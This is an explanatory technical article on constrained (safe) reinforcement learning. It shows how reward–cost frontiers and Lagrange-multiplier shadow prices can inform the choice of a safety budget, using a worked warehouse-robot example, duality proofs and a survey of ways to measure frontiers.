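# Choosing a Safety Budget from Reward–Cost Frontiers and Shadow Prices

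## What are a safety budget, a reward–cost frontier and a shadow price?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward in total. Some behaviour that earns reward also does harm. For example, a robot that hurries between shelves delivers more parcels but bumps into more people. A common remedy, called safe or constrained reinforcement learning, records the harm as a separate number, the cost, and trains the agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost under a limit, the safety budget. Researchers have applied this method to walking robots, electricity networks and language models. For language models, a harmful answer counts as cost.

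Somebody has to choose the safety budget. If it is too tight, the robot may be nearly useless, and if it is too loose, people may suffer harm for almost no benefit. The reward–cost frontier and the shadow price might help with the choice. The frontier is a curve that gives the highest total reward any policy can earn within each possible budget. The shadow price, a term from economics, is the steepness of that curve at a given budget, or the reward lost when the budget tightens by one unit.

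A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The policy's *return*, J_R(π), is its total reward per episode, averaged over many episodes. For a warehouse robot, an episode might be one shift. The policy's *cost*, J_C(π), is the same average for costs, and the designer decides what counts as a cost. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, OpenAI, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. By default, Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to every step on which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so J_C is roughly the average number of unsafe steps per episode. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) also has costs that grow with the size of the violation, such as how far a robot has pushed into a hazardous region.

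A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, puts these pieces together. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward, one or more costs, and a limit d for each cost. With a single cost, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) over the allowed policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Most practical methods work on a penalised version of the same problem, in which the quantity of interest is

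J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The weight λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. It subtracts λ units of return for every unit of cost above the budget and adds λ units for every unit below. This can enforce a hard limit if, for each policy, we choose λ ≥ 0 to minimize the expression. If the policy is over budget, the expression falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy is within budget, the minimum is J_R, reached at λ = 0. A policy that maximizes this minimum therefore solves the constrained problem. Papers usually reverse the order and put the choice of λ on the outside, because the inner step is then ordinary reinforcement learning with an altered reward. Duality theory addresses whether this swap changes the result.

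The limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A robot that touches something exactly twice every shift has an average cost of 2, and so does a robot that has nineteen clean shifts and then forty contacts on the twentieth. The uneven pattern is the realistic one, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026), since a robot that has just collided with something is more likely to get into further trouble soon after. Designers who care about the bad shifts can instead limit, for example, the probability that the total cost exceeds some level, or the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes, though the plain average is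 still the standard form.

### A warehouse robot with three policies

Suppose a warehouse has only three trained policies for its robot. Policy A moves slowly, makes no contact with people or objects, and delivers 40 parcels a shift. Policy B moves at a normal pace and delivers 70, with 2 expected contacts. Policy C moves fast and delivers 90, with 10 expected contacts.

The policy that the penalised form picks depends on λ. With λ = 5, each contact subtracts five deliveries' worth of score, so policies A, B and C score 40, 60 and 40 (leaving out the constant 5d, which is the same for all), and B wins. With λ = 1 the scores are 40, 68 and 80, so C wins. With λ = 20 they are 40, 30 and −110, so A wins. Any λ strictly between 2.5 and 15 selects B. A designer who wanted "about two contacts" but didn't know these numbers could find a suitable λ only by training. One reason Ray and colleagues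 gave for stating safety requirements as limits rather than penalties is that no designer can check, before running the algorithm, which penalty weight corresponds to the safety level they have in mind.

Suppose the budget is 1 contact per shift. Policy B exceeds it, so a warehouse limited to a single policy would have to run A and accept 40 deliveries. It can do better with a *mixture policy*, which picks one of several policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. If the robot runs B on a fraction p of shifts and A on the rest, its expected contacts are 2p and its expected deliveries are 40 + 30p. A budget of d therefore allows p = d/2, which gives 40 + 15d deliveries. At d = 2 the robot runs B on every shift. For budgets between 2 and 10, it can mix B with C. Running C on a fraction q of shifts gives 2 + 8q contacts and 70 + 20q deliveries, so the budget allows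 q = (d − 2)/8. At d = 10 the robot runs C on every shift, and a larger budget adds no deliveries. Mixing A directly with C does worse, yielding 50 deliveries at a budget of 2, compared with 70 for B.

The highest return that any allowed policy reaches with cost at most d is the *value of the budget*, v(d). For the warehouse robot it is:

- v(d) = 40 + 15d, for budgets from 0 to 2;
- v(d) = 70 + 2.5(d − 2), for budgets from 2 to 10;
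- v(d) = 90, for budgets of 10 or more.

The *reward–cost frontier* is this curve up to the point where it goes flat. Along the frontier, return cannot rise without cost rising too. The *shadow price* at a given budget is the slope of the curve at that budget.

| Budget d (contacts per shift) | Best policy | v(d), deliveries | Shadow price, deliveries per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A on half the shifts, B on half | 55 | 15 |
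| 5 | B on five shifts in eight, C on three | 77.5 | 2.5 |
| 12 | C on every shift | 90 | 0 |

A budget is *binding* when loosening it would raise the best attainable return. The budgets of 1 and 5 are binding, but the budget of 12 is not, so its shadow price is zero. At the corner d = 2, the shadow price depends on the direction of the change. Tightening the budget loses 15 deliveries per contact, while loosening it gains 2.5 per contact.

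Shadow prices have units, as Lee (2026) stresses in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. If an objective is in dollars and a limit is in kilowatts, the shadow price is in dollars per kilowatt. The idea works for any scarce resource. *CLAUSE* (2025), which describes a question-answering system with budgets for tokens, delay and the amount of material it looks up, interprets the multiplier on the token budget as the accuracy gained per additional token. That interpretation depends on a theorem that the optimal λ equals the slope of v(d) under certain conditions.

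The robot illustrates two warnings in Lee. First, the price describes the change in the best attainable performance after somebody has found the new best policy. When the budget drops from 5 to 4, the old mixture breaks the limit, and the loss of 2.5 deliveries applies only once the robot has switched to running C on one shift in four. Second, the price is local. Cutting the budget from 5 contacts to 1 loses 22.5 deliveries, not the 10 found by multiplying 2.5 by four, because the curve steepens below d = 2.

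### Strict or loose?

Whether a safety budget is lax or strict can be judged only from the reward–cost frontier. For the warehouse robot, a budget of 25 contacts has no effect, since even the fastest policy makes only 10. A budget of 5 constrains it only mildly, and giving up one more contact would lose about 3% of deliveries. In a crowded packing hall, the same robot's three policies make 0, 20 and 100 contacts for the same numbers of deliveries. There a budget of 25 allows about 71 deliveries out of a possible 90, and a budget of 5 allows fewer than 48.

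The unit of a safety budget can also vary. Many papers, including *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), define return and cost as discounted sums, in which an event k steps ahead is weighted by γ^k, with γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a robot that makes contact on one step in four forever has a discounted cost of about 25, but a plain count of about 250 over a thousand steps.

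Li and colleagues showed that the same cost limit can have very different effects on different tasks. They trained agents on simulated robot tasks with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that adjusts λ during training, first using the customary limit for each task and then a uniform limit of 20. For HalfCheetah, a running robot with a speed limit, raising the cost limit from the usual 5 to 20 increased return from 2,619 to 2,803. That is a gain of 7%, not much more than the spread between training runs. For Push, in which a robot shoves a box to a target, lowering the limit from 35 to 20 cut return from 4.77 to 1.81. For Button, lowering it from 40 to 20 cut return from 8.96 to 2.62. The uniform limit was therefore loose for HalfCheetah but reduced return by more than 60% on the other two tasks. The customary limits avoid this because researchers scale them to the difficulty of each task,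 which requires some prior knowledge of its reward–cost curve.

Between the two limits, HalfCheetah's return changed by about 12 points per unit of cost and Button's by about 0.3. HalfCheetah's slope is nearly forty times as steep, but the change is small relative to the robot's return. Return is on different scales in the two tasks, so we can judge whether a shadow price is high or low only by comparing it with v(d).

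Spoor and colleagues measured frontiers for eight such tasks and concluded that the slope of the frontier, not the numerical limit, determines how restrictive a safety requirement is. They also observed that people often set cost limits arbitrarily.

### Why training cannot choose the budget

The algorithms take d as given. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to a "predefined safety threshold", and Ray and colleagues call it "a human-selected hyperparameter". Safety Gym supplies the cost signals and, by design, leaves the threshold to the system designer. In the usual training loop, λ rises after each round in which the measured cost exceeds d and falls otherwise, while d stays constant.

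Optimising d along with the policy would not tell us which budget to choose. Any policy that fits within a budget also fits within a larger one, so v(d) never falls as d grows. An agent that chose d to maximise return would therefore choose 10 contacts or more, while one that chose it to minimise cost would choose zero contacts and make 40 deliveries. Choosing a budget in between requires a judgement about how many deliveries a contact is worth, which neither the reward signal nor the cost signal contains.

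Li and colleagues study problems in which nobody has written down a cost function or a limit. Their method learns both from labels that compare pairs of runs and mark each run as safe or unsafe, so people still set the limit, but implicitly through the labels.

The frontier also doesn't show how bad a contact is. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, a level of cost below which further reductions no longer make the system usefully safer. If a warehouse knew that level, say from injury records, it could set the budget there, and the curve would only show how many deliveries it gave up by doing so. If the level is unknown, the curve plays a larger role in choosing the budget.

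### One policy or the whole curve

Reports on a trained system usually give one point, such as "70 deliveries, 2 contacts, within budget". A manager can see from this that the robot complies. The whole curve would also show that allowing the first two contacts added 30 deliveries and that allowing the next eight would add only 20, which is a good reason to stay near 2 rather than go to 10. Spoor and colleagues object to single points when comparing training methods. They find that the best method changes with the limit, so they recommend testing each method at several limits. A single point is even less useful for choosing a budget, since it omits the alternatives.

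A single reported policy may not lie on the frontier. In a small language-model experiment, Li and colleagues trained one model for helpfulness alone and another with their own constrained method. The first scored 2.78 on reward and −0.57 on cost, on a learned scale where lower is safer. The second did better on both, scoring 4.22 and −3.03, so the first was well inside the frontier and its score could not show how much reward must be given up for safety. The effect of a budget can also depend on the training. *OmniPiano* (2026) reports results for simulated piano-playing robots trained with two algorithms under four cost limits. One algorithm did worse under the two strict limits than under the two loose ones, as expected. The other had its lowest key-press accuracy under the loosest limit. Key-press accuracy is not quite the return, but loosening a limit cannot make the best attainable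 policy worse, so training is the most likely cause.

A manager who sees the frontier and the shadow price knows more about deliveries than one who sees a single compliant policy, but a price measured in deliveries might draw attention to the deliveries lost to safety and away from what safety protects. The warehouse frontier curves smoothly because the robot may randomise between policies from shift to shift. If nobody would accept a robot that runs its most reckless policy three shifts in eight, the frontier can have a dent, which makes it *non-convex*, and then the multiplier and the slope need not agree. How useful the frontier and the price are depends on how a dent affects them and on whether people who see both choose a better-informed budget.

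## Why is the Lagrange multiplier the marginal price of a tighter budget?

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight in a training objective, and a shadow price is the slope of a frontier. For the warehouse robot with a budget of 5 contacts, both equal 2.5 deliveries per contact, though the definitions alone don't make them equal. They are equal because the constrained problem can be rewritten as a *linear programme*, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. To rewrite it, we describe a policy by how often it takes each action instead of by how it chooses actions.

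### Counting steps

A policy's return is a complicated function of its action probabilities. What the robot does in one aisle affects which aisles it reaches later, so doubling the probability of a risky action need not double the cost. The *occupancy measure* of a policy, ρ(s, a), removes this complication. It is the expected number of steps per episode on which the agent is in state s and takes action a. If such a step earns r(s, a) and costs c(s, a) on average, then

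J_R = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) and J_C = Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a),

where the sums run over all states and actions. Both are linear in ρ, so the average of two occupancy measures has the average of their returns and the average of their costs.

The warehouse robot's three policies fit this description if we add some detail. Suppose a shift lasts 400 steps, with 300 in quiet aisles and 100 near packing stations where people work. A slow step delivers 0.1 parcels on average and never causes a contact. A fast step delivers 0.2 parcels in the aisles and 0.3 near the stations. Fast steps cause one contact per 150 steps in the aisles and eight per 100 steps near the stations. The robot can then follow four fixed rules. A, B and C are the old policies, and D is new.

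| Policy | Aisles, slow steps | Aisles, fast steps | Stations, slow steps | Stations, fast steps | Deliveries | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 300 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 300 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| D | 300 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 8 |

Policy D hurries only where people are, and it lies well below the frontier, since a budget of 8 contacts is worth 85 deliveries.

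In this warehouse the split between aisles and stations is fixed. In general an agent's actions change where it goes, and some sets of step counts are impossible because the agent cannot be in a state more often than it arrives there. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, write out the conditions for a system that runs forever, where ρ(s, a) is the long-run fraction of steps. The fractions are non-negative, they sum to one, and for every state s′ they satisfy

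Σ ρ(s′, a) = Σ ρ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a),

where the left side sums over actions, the right side sums over states and actions, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The equation balances the time spent in a state against the arrivals there. Luo and Pappas prove that every set of fractions meeting these conditions belongs to some policy. To find that policy, we divide ρ(s, a) by the total time spent in s, which gives the probability of taking a there. Their proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that every policy with fixed action probabilities eventually settles into a single recurring set of states.

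Discounting and fixed-length episodes change the balance equations but leave them linear. Shwartz and Altman (1991) related all of these cases to one generic linear programme and studied how the optimum changes with the problem's parameters. Among other results, they found conditions under which the optimal value varies continuously with the discount factor. Altman later covered the subject in a book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999).

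Because every condition on ρ is linear, the possible occupancy measures form a *polytope*, a many-dimensional polygon with flat faces. Luo and Pappas show that its corners are the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, and that neighbouring corners differ in a single state. Policies A and B differ only in the aisles, and B and C only near the stations. A and C differ in both places, so mixtures of them lie in the interior and make fewer deliveries than other policies with the same cost.

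A point on the edge between two neighbouring corners needs randomness in only one state. A robot with a budget of 5 contacts can run C on three shifts in eight, or it can go fast on three-eighths of its steps near the stations in every shift. Both give 77.5 deliveries and 5 contacts on average, and a warehouse manager might well prefer the second. Both fractions are three-eighths only because B and C visit the stations equally often. If one policy were in the critical state on 10% of steps and its neighbour on 30%, then by Luo and Pappas's formula the halfway point would require the first policy's action on only a quarter of visits. Discounted problems also allow policies that eventually follow one fixed deterministic rule. *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies in some constrained discounted cost models* (2010) improves an algorithm for finding such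 policies by using the way an optimal randomised policy shifts with the cost limit.

### Why the frontier bends only one way

Cost and return are both linear in ρ, so the attainable pairs of cost and return form a polygon, the projection of the polytope onto two dimensions. For the robot, the polygon has four corners, A, B, C and D. The value v(d) follows the polygon's upper edge from A through B to C and is flat after that. This function is piecewise linear because the edges are straight, and it is *concave*, meaning that its slope never rises as the budget grows.

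Concavity also has a short proof that needs no polytope but does rely on being able to randomise between policies. Given two budgets, d₁ and d₂, and the best policy for each, a mixture can use the first policy with probability w and the second with probability 1 − w, choosing at the start of every episode. Its expected cost is at most w d₁ + (1 − w) d₂ and its return is w v(d₁) + (1 − w) v(d₂). The best policy for the intermediate budget does at least as well, so the curve never falls below the straight line between two of its points.

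A problem with two actions and twenty states already has more than a million deterministic policies. The frontier of a realistic problem can therefore consist of many short segments and look like a smooth curve.

### The proof

Section by section along the frontier, the multiplier has to match the slope, and linear-programming duality is what makes this work. For each budget d that some policy can meet, duality guarantees a multiplier λ* ≥ 0 at which the best penalised score equals v(d). The *duality gap*, the difference between these two numbers, is then zero, at least when the agent may choose among all randomised policies. It follows that no policy π can score more than v(d) at λ*:

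J_R(π) − λ* (J_C(π) − d) ≤ v(d).

The best policy for budget d and the multiplier λ* form a *saddle point*. The policy maximizes the score at λ*, and λ* minimizes the policy's score over all λ ≥ 0.

Now take any other budget d′ and let π′ be the best policy for it. Its return is v(d′) and its cost is at most d′. Putting π′ into the inequality gives

v(d′) − λ* (J_C(π′) − d) ≤ v(d).

Replacing J_C(π′) with d′, which is at least as large, can only reduce the left side because λ* is not negative. The inequality therefore still holds, and rearranging it gives

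v(d′) ≤ v(d) + λ* (d′ − d).

As a function of d′, the right side is a straight line with slope λ*. The line touches the frontier at d and never falls below it. If the frontier has a single slope at d, the line must have the same slope, so λ* is the shadow price.

At λ = 2.5, the robot's policy B scores 70 − 5 = 65 and policy C scores 90 − 25 = 65, while A scores 40 (all without the constant λd). Because B and C tie, every mixture of them also scores 65. If λ were slightly higher, only B would be optimal and the robot would make 2 contacts; if it were slightly lower, only C would be optimal and the robot would make 10. A policy with exactly 5 contacts is therefore optimal only at the tie, where C's 20 extra deliveries offset its 8 extra contacts, which gives λ = 20/8 = 2.5 deliveries per contact.

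The same arithmetic applies to single steps. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) shows that a policy is optimal for a constrained problem if it solves an unconstrained one in which each step's reward includes the constraint terms weighted by multipliers, which the paper interprets as prices. For the robot, a fast step near the stations adds 0.2 parcels and 0.08 contacts compared with a slow one, so it is worth taking when the price of a contact is below 2.5 parcels. A fast step in the aisles adds 0.1 parcels and 1/150 of a contact, so it is worth taking at any price below 15. These two thresholds are the slopes of the frontier.

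Economists had the idea of a shadow price well before anyone applied it to sequential decisions. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (Gao, 2019) credits the economist Tinbergen with proposing it in the 1930s and Kantorovich with showing that it equals the multiplier at the optimum. Analysts first studied this relation in linear programmes, then extended it to convex problems. It also holds for the constrained decision problem, which is a linear programme in ρ.

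### Large changes

The inequality holds for every budget d′, however far from d. Tightening the budget by some amount lowers the optimal reward by at least λ* times that amount, and loosening it raises the optimal reward by at most λ* times that amount.

At a budget of 5 contacts, the marginal price is 2.5 deliveries per contact. At that price, tightening the budget to 1 contact should lose the robot 10 deliveries, but it actually loses 22.5. Loosening the budget to 12 should gain 17.5 deliveries, but the actual gain is 12.5 because deliveries stop increasing after 10 contacts. A manager who extrapolates from one multiplier will therefore be too optimistic in both directions.

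Smooth problems behave the same way. Lee gives the example of minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, where the multiplier is 2. Raising the limit by 0.01 reduces the objective by 0.0199, almost exactly the predicted 0.02. Raising it by 1 reduces the objective by 1 instead of the predicted 2, and lowering it by 1 adds 3 instead of 2.

We can also bound the loss from above by using the multiplier at the tighter budget. A lemma in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves this by the same argument with the two budgets exchanged: the loss from tightening is at most the change in the limit times the multiplier that is optimal after the change. For a tightening from d to d′, the two bounds together are

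λ*(d) × (d − d′) ≤ v(d) − v(d′) ≤ λ*(d′) × (d − d′).

For a cut from 5 contacts to 1, this puts the loss between 10 and 60 deliveries. The range is wide, but finding it takes only the multipliers. A designer who has solved the problem at both budgets also knows the two values, 55 and 77.5, and can use them to bound the value at budgets in between. At 3 contacts, concavity implies that v(3) is at least 66.25, and the line through the point at 5 implies that it is at most 72.5, which is the true value. The lines through the two solved points cross at a budget of 2 and a value of 70, which is policy B, although neither run used a budget of 2.

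Software for linear programmes usually reports each shadow price along with the range over which it stays constant. For the robot, it would report 2.5 deliveries per contact, valid from 2 to 10 contacts. Within that range the price is exact, because the optimal policy mixes the same two rules and only the proportions change. Outside the range it is only a bound. The range is as useful as the price to someone choosing a budget, because a price of 2.5 that held only from 4.9 to 5.1 contacts would be nearly useless.

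### Corners have two prices

At exactly 2 contacts the frontier has a corner and no single slope. Dividing the main inequality by d′ − d, for budgets just above and just below d, shows that an optimal multiplier is never smaller than the slope on the right or larger than the slope on the left. Every number between the two slopes is optimal. Here are the optimal multipliers for the robot, with the deliveries lost by tightening slightly and gained by loosening slightly, per contact:

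| Budget d | Optimal λ* | Price of tightening | Price of loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 or more | impossible to tighten | 15 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 15 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 to 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A training run with a budget of 2 contacts might solve the problem correctly and finish at λ = 8, even though 8 is the wrong price for either tightening or loosening the budget. A report on a budget at a corner should therefore give both prices. One way to find them is to solve the problem again at, say, 1.9 and 2.1 contacts, where the multiplier is unique.

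Gao gives an example of such a corner, minimising a function that equals 2x when x is positive and x when x is negative, subject to x ≥ 0. The optimum is x = 0, and any multiplier from 1 to 2 satisfies the optimality conditions. Gao concludes that a multiplier is only an upper bound on the shadow price and recommends the smallest one as the best bound. The smallest multiplier suits somebody who wants to know the benefit of more of a resource, which is how Gao defines the price. In the example, letting x fall slightly below zero lowers the function by 1 per unit. People setting a safety budget more often want to know how much a stricter limit would worsen the objective, which the largest multiplier gives. Requiring x to be slightly above zero raises the function by 2 per unit.

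When the budget is zero, the range of optimal multipliers has no upper limit, because no policy can make fewer than zero contacts. The usual update changes λ in proportion to measured cost minus the budget. This difference is never negative here, so λ never falls. Its final value depends on the step size and the length of training, so we can't treat it as a price.

### Budgets that do not bind

When the best policy π* for budget d costs less than d, the multiplier λ* is zero. This follows from *complementary slackness*, the property that the product λ* × (d − J_C(π*)) is zero. By the saddle point, no policy scores more than v(d) at λ*, and π* scores v(d) plus this product. Neither factor is negative, so the product must be zero. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that in constrained decision problems with any number of limits,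 for each limit, either the multiplier is zero or the policy meets the limit exactly.

This is why the robot's shadow price is zero at a budget of 12, where policy C leaves 2 contacts unused. By the same rule, a training run that ends with a cost far below its limit and a large λ has not reached the optimum, and we can't read the slope of the frontier from either number.

A policy can use its whole budget even when the multiplier is zero. Lee gives the example of minimising (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ a. For a below 3, the multiplier is 2(3 − a). At a = 3 it is zero, even though x is at its limit. The robot's multiplier is also zero at a budget of 10, where it uses all 10 contacts but would gain no reward from an eleventh.

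### Units

λ is measured in units of return per unit of cost, so it changes when either unit changes. If the warehouse counted contacts per hundred shifts and still counted deliveries per shift, the price at a budget of 5 would be 0.025 instead of 2.5. If we multiply return and cost by the same factor, λ stays the same. This happens in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, which multiplies both discounted sums by 1 − γ to turn them into per-step averages. Training code that rescales only the reward changes λ without changing the problem.

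We can compare prices across tasks by removing the units. Multiplying λ* by d and dividing by v(d) gives the percentage of return lost when the budget tightens by 1%. For the robot, this is about 0.16% at a budget of 5 and about 0.27% at a budget of 1. The price per contact is six times as high at the lower budget, but 1% of that budget is only one-fifth as many contacts.

### Several budgets at once

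A system with several limits has one multiplier for each. The proof is the same, and the inequality becomes

v(d′) ≤ v(d) + Σ λ_k* (d′_k − d_k),

with a sum over the limits k. Each λ_k* is the price of limit k while the other limits stay fixed.

*CLAUSE*, the question-answering system mentioned earlier, has three such prices. It collects linked facts from a large database and limits the number of edits to its working collection, the number of interaction steps (a stand-in for delay) and the number of tokens it passes to a language model. Each multiplier rises when average use exceeds the corresponding budget and falls otherwise. The prices directly affect decisions. For example, the system adds a link only if the link's relevance score exceeds the edit price times the cost of the edit. An operator can set hard caps, or fix the prices and let them determine usage.

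The paper states that, "under standard regularity", each optimal multiplier equals the derivative of the best attainable value with respect to its budget. On this reading, the step and token multipliers are each the accuracy gained from one more unit of their resource. The prices can depend on each other. If the edit budget is so tight that the system can't collect enough text to use up its tokens, the token price is zero, but loosening the edit budget may make it positive.

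Overlapping limits make individual prices ambiguous. Suppose the warehouse limits contacts to 5 and incident reports to 10, and every contact produces exactly two reports. The two limits are then equivalent, and any non-negative pair of multipliers with λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 2.5 is optimal. Loosening either limit alone gains nothing, because the other still holds. Tightening the contact limit by one loses 2.5 deliveries, and tightening the report limit by one loses 1.25. Someone who saw λ₁ = 0 in a log might wrongly conclude that the contact limit could be tightened without losing deliveries. Lee gives the same warning about redundant constraints in general.

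*CLAUSE* supports its interpretation of the multipliers with theory but very little measurement. It reports a single aggregate multiplier, 0.004, from a test on questions about films with an edge budget of 0.5 and a latency budget of 0.7. It gives no separate values for the three resources and does not compare a multiplier with the measured change in accuracy when a budget moves. The paper also treats the larger multiplier as a merit, since a competing method with one multiplier reached only 0.001. But if the multiplier is a shadow price, a larger value means that tightening the budgets lowers accuracy more, which is not evidence that the system learned its limits better.

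There are also reasons to doubt that 0.004 is an optimal multiplier. Only 34% of episodes met the constraints, and the average latency cost was 0.738, above the limit of 0.7 if the two figures share a scale. An optimal policy would meet the limit on average. In a separate comparison, a version trained without multipliers used 28% more edges and 8% more time than the full system but was less accurate (85.0% against 87.3%). Extra resources cannot lower the best attainable accuracy, so this version was below the frontier, where the theorem does not apply.

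One could test the two-sided bound directly by training the system with latency budgets of 0.70 and 0.75, keeping the other limits fixed, and checking whether the gain in accuracy falls between 0.05 times the latency multiplier at the looser budget and 0.05 times the multiplier at the tighter one. If the multipliers are around 0.004, the predicted gain is about 0.0002, or one extra correct answer in 5,000 questions, which noise between training runs would probably hide.

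## How is a frontier measured, and what shapes have been found?

The warehouse frontier came from arithmetic on four known policies. For a system that learns by trial and error, nobody has such a list, so the only way to estimate v(d) is to train policies and measure what they do. Each trained policy gives a lower bound on the frontier. If a robot makes 5 contacts and 74 deliveries per shift, then v(5) is at least 74, but it may well be higher, because training can stop short of the best policy. Apart from measurement noise, a measured frontier can only lie on or below the real one. Researchers have four main ways to measure a frontier, which differ in the resources they need and the points they can find.

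### Fixing the multiplier

In a *fixed-multiplier sweep*, a researcher trains an agent with ordinary reinforcement learning on reward minus λ times cost, keeping λ constant, and plots the agent's return and cost as one point. The researcher then repeats this for other values of λ. The method needs no special algorithm, but it needs a separate training run for each combination of λ and *seed*, the random starting number that makes two runs of the same program turn out differently.

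Nobody knows beforehand where the points of a sweep will land. Spoor and colleagues used 25 values of λ from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% larger than the one before. Suppose we swept the warehouse robot with the same values and training always found the best policy. The first 17 values, up to about 2.15, would all produce policy C and the other eight would all produce policy B, so 25 training runs would give only two points. The straight line between them would be exactly right, since the robot can mix B with C. But policy A becomes optimal only above λ = 15, so the sweep would miss the whole part of the frontier below 2 contacts, where tightening the budget loses the most deliveries. If the frontier is non-convex, a sweep also skips every point inside a dent.

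*SHAPO* (2026), which proposes a modified policy update, varies the initial value of λ instead of holding λ fixed. In theory the initial value should not matter, because with a fixed budget λ should converge to λ* from any starting point. A curve that depends on the initial value therefore reflects how far training has progressed, and it may lie well below v(d). The modified algorithms reached a better trade-off than the originals in every setting tested. Since the tasks were the same, the original curves must have been below the best attainable returns, so a measured curve depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

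### Fixing the budget

A *budget sweep*, which optimisation textbooks call the ε-constraint method, solves the constrained problem once for each of many budgets. Each run adjusts λ up and down until the cost settles near the limit. For the warehouse robot, 25 budgets between 0 and 10 contacts would give 25 different points, including one at zero. People can also place the points where they expect to make their decision, say six budgets between 1 and 4. A budget sweep takes as many training runs as a multiplier sweep of the same size, and each run that converges also gives a λ, which estimates the slope at that point.

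In practice, constrained training often misses its budget. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian at budgets of 15, 25 and 35 on the hardest level of a simulated task called FormulaOne. It found no usable frontier in that range, because tightening the budget only widened the violation. The violation would widen even if the agent ignored its budget and behaved the same each time, since lowering the budget by ten adds ten units to the overshoot. The sweep used one seed and a million training steps, compared with 35 million steps for Spoor and colleagues, so we can't tell whether no policy could meet these budgets or the agent needed more training.

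When a budget sweep misses its targets, the points are still useful if we plot each policy's return against its actual cost. A policy trained for a budget of 15 whose actual cost is 40 is evidence about v(40).

### One policy for every budget

Both kinds of sweep train a new policy from scratch for every point. Another approach is to train a single policy that takes the budget as an extra input, so an operator can change the budget after training and trace the curve by running only test episodes.

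Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed an early version in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent gathers experience under only three budgets, 20, 40 and 60, and then must act under any budget from 10 to 70. The method assumes that the future reward or cost expected from an action is the product of two lists of numbers, one that depends only on the situation and the action and one that depends only on the budget. What the agent learns about situations at a budget of 40 therefore carries over to a budget of 45.

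The policy then improves in two steps. For each budget, the method first works out an ideal change to the current policy, which multiplies the probability of each action by

exp((Q_r − λ Q_c) / η),

where Q_r and Q_c are the future reward and cost expected after the action, and η limits how far the policy can move at once. A small convex optimisation finds λ and η for each budget. The policy network then learns to imitate these ideal changes for all the budgets together. The calculation yields a λ for every budget, but each λ is the price within a single improvement step, in which the new policy must stay close to the old one, so we can't yet read it as the slope of the frontier.

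Yao and colleagues tested the policies on five simulated robot tasks at 13 budgets, with five seeds. The average violation, the amount by which cost exceeds the budget (or zero when it doesn't), ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 across the tasks. Two simpler agents, which received the budget as an ordinary input to a standard algorithm, had average violations of 2.8 to 23.7.

The team also compared its method with training separate policies and blending the two nearest for any budget in between. On four of the tasks, blending three policies gave an average violation of 16.7, and blending six gave 12.5, against 0.7 for the single policy. Doubling the number of separate runs therefore seems to help only a little, but the blending method put separate policies at a disadvantage. It combined the two policies at every step, weighting them by their distance from the target budget. A mixture policy, which picks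 one of the two at random for each episode, would have an expected cost exactly in between, so it would meet an intermediate budget whenever the two policies met theirs. On Drone-Run, in which a simulated drone flies fast between two boundaries, the blend of three policies overshot by about 60 on average at untrained budgets and, by subtraction, about 7 at the trained ones. Most of the violation on that task therefore came from blending and from extending the blend beyond the trained range.

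Yao and colleagues acknowledge that convex optimisation makes their single-policy method slower than ordinary Lagrangian training. Their theory also assumes that a polynomial in the budget can approximate the second list of numbers, so the method would probably round off a sharp corner in the frontier between two trained budgets.

*Offline* methods learn from a fixed collection of recorded episodes, without new trial and error. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a sequence model, similar to a language model, that receives a target cost and produces actions. Its actual cost followed the target closely and stayed below it. For some targets higher than any cost in the recorded data, the curve went flat. On a graph, this looks like the flat end of a frontier, where the shadow price is zero, but the cause may only be that the data contains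 no riskier episodes. One should check the highest cost in the data before concluding that a budget no longer binds.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) trains a policy without the multiplier. The method first learns the lowest future cost achievable after each action in each situation. The policy tracks its remaining budget and may take an action only if this lowest cost fits within that budget. It learns to maximise reward among the permitted actions.

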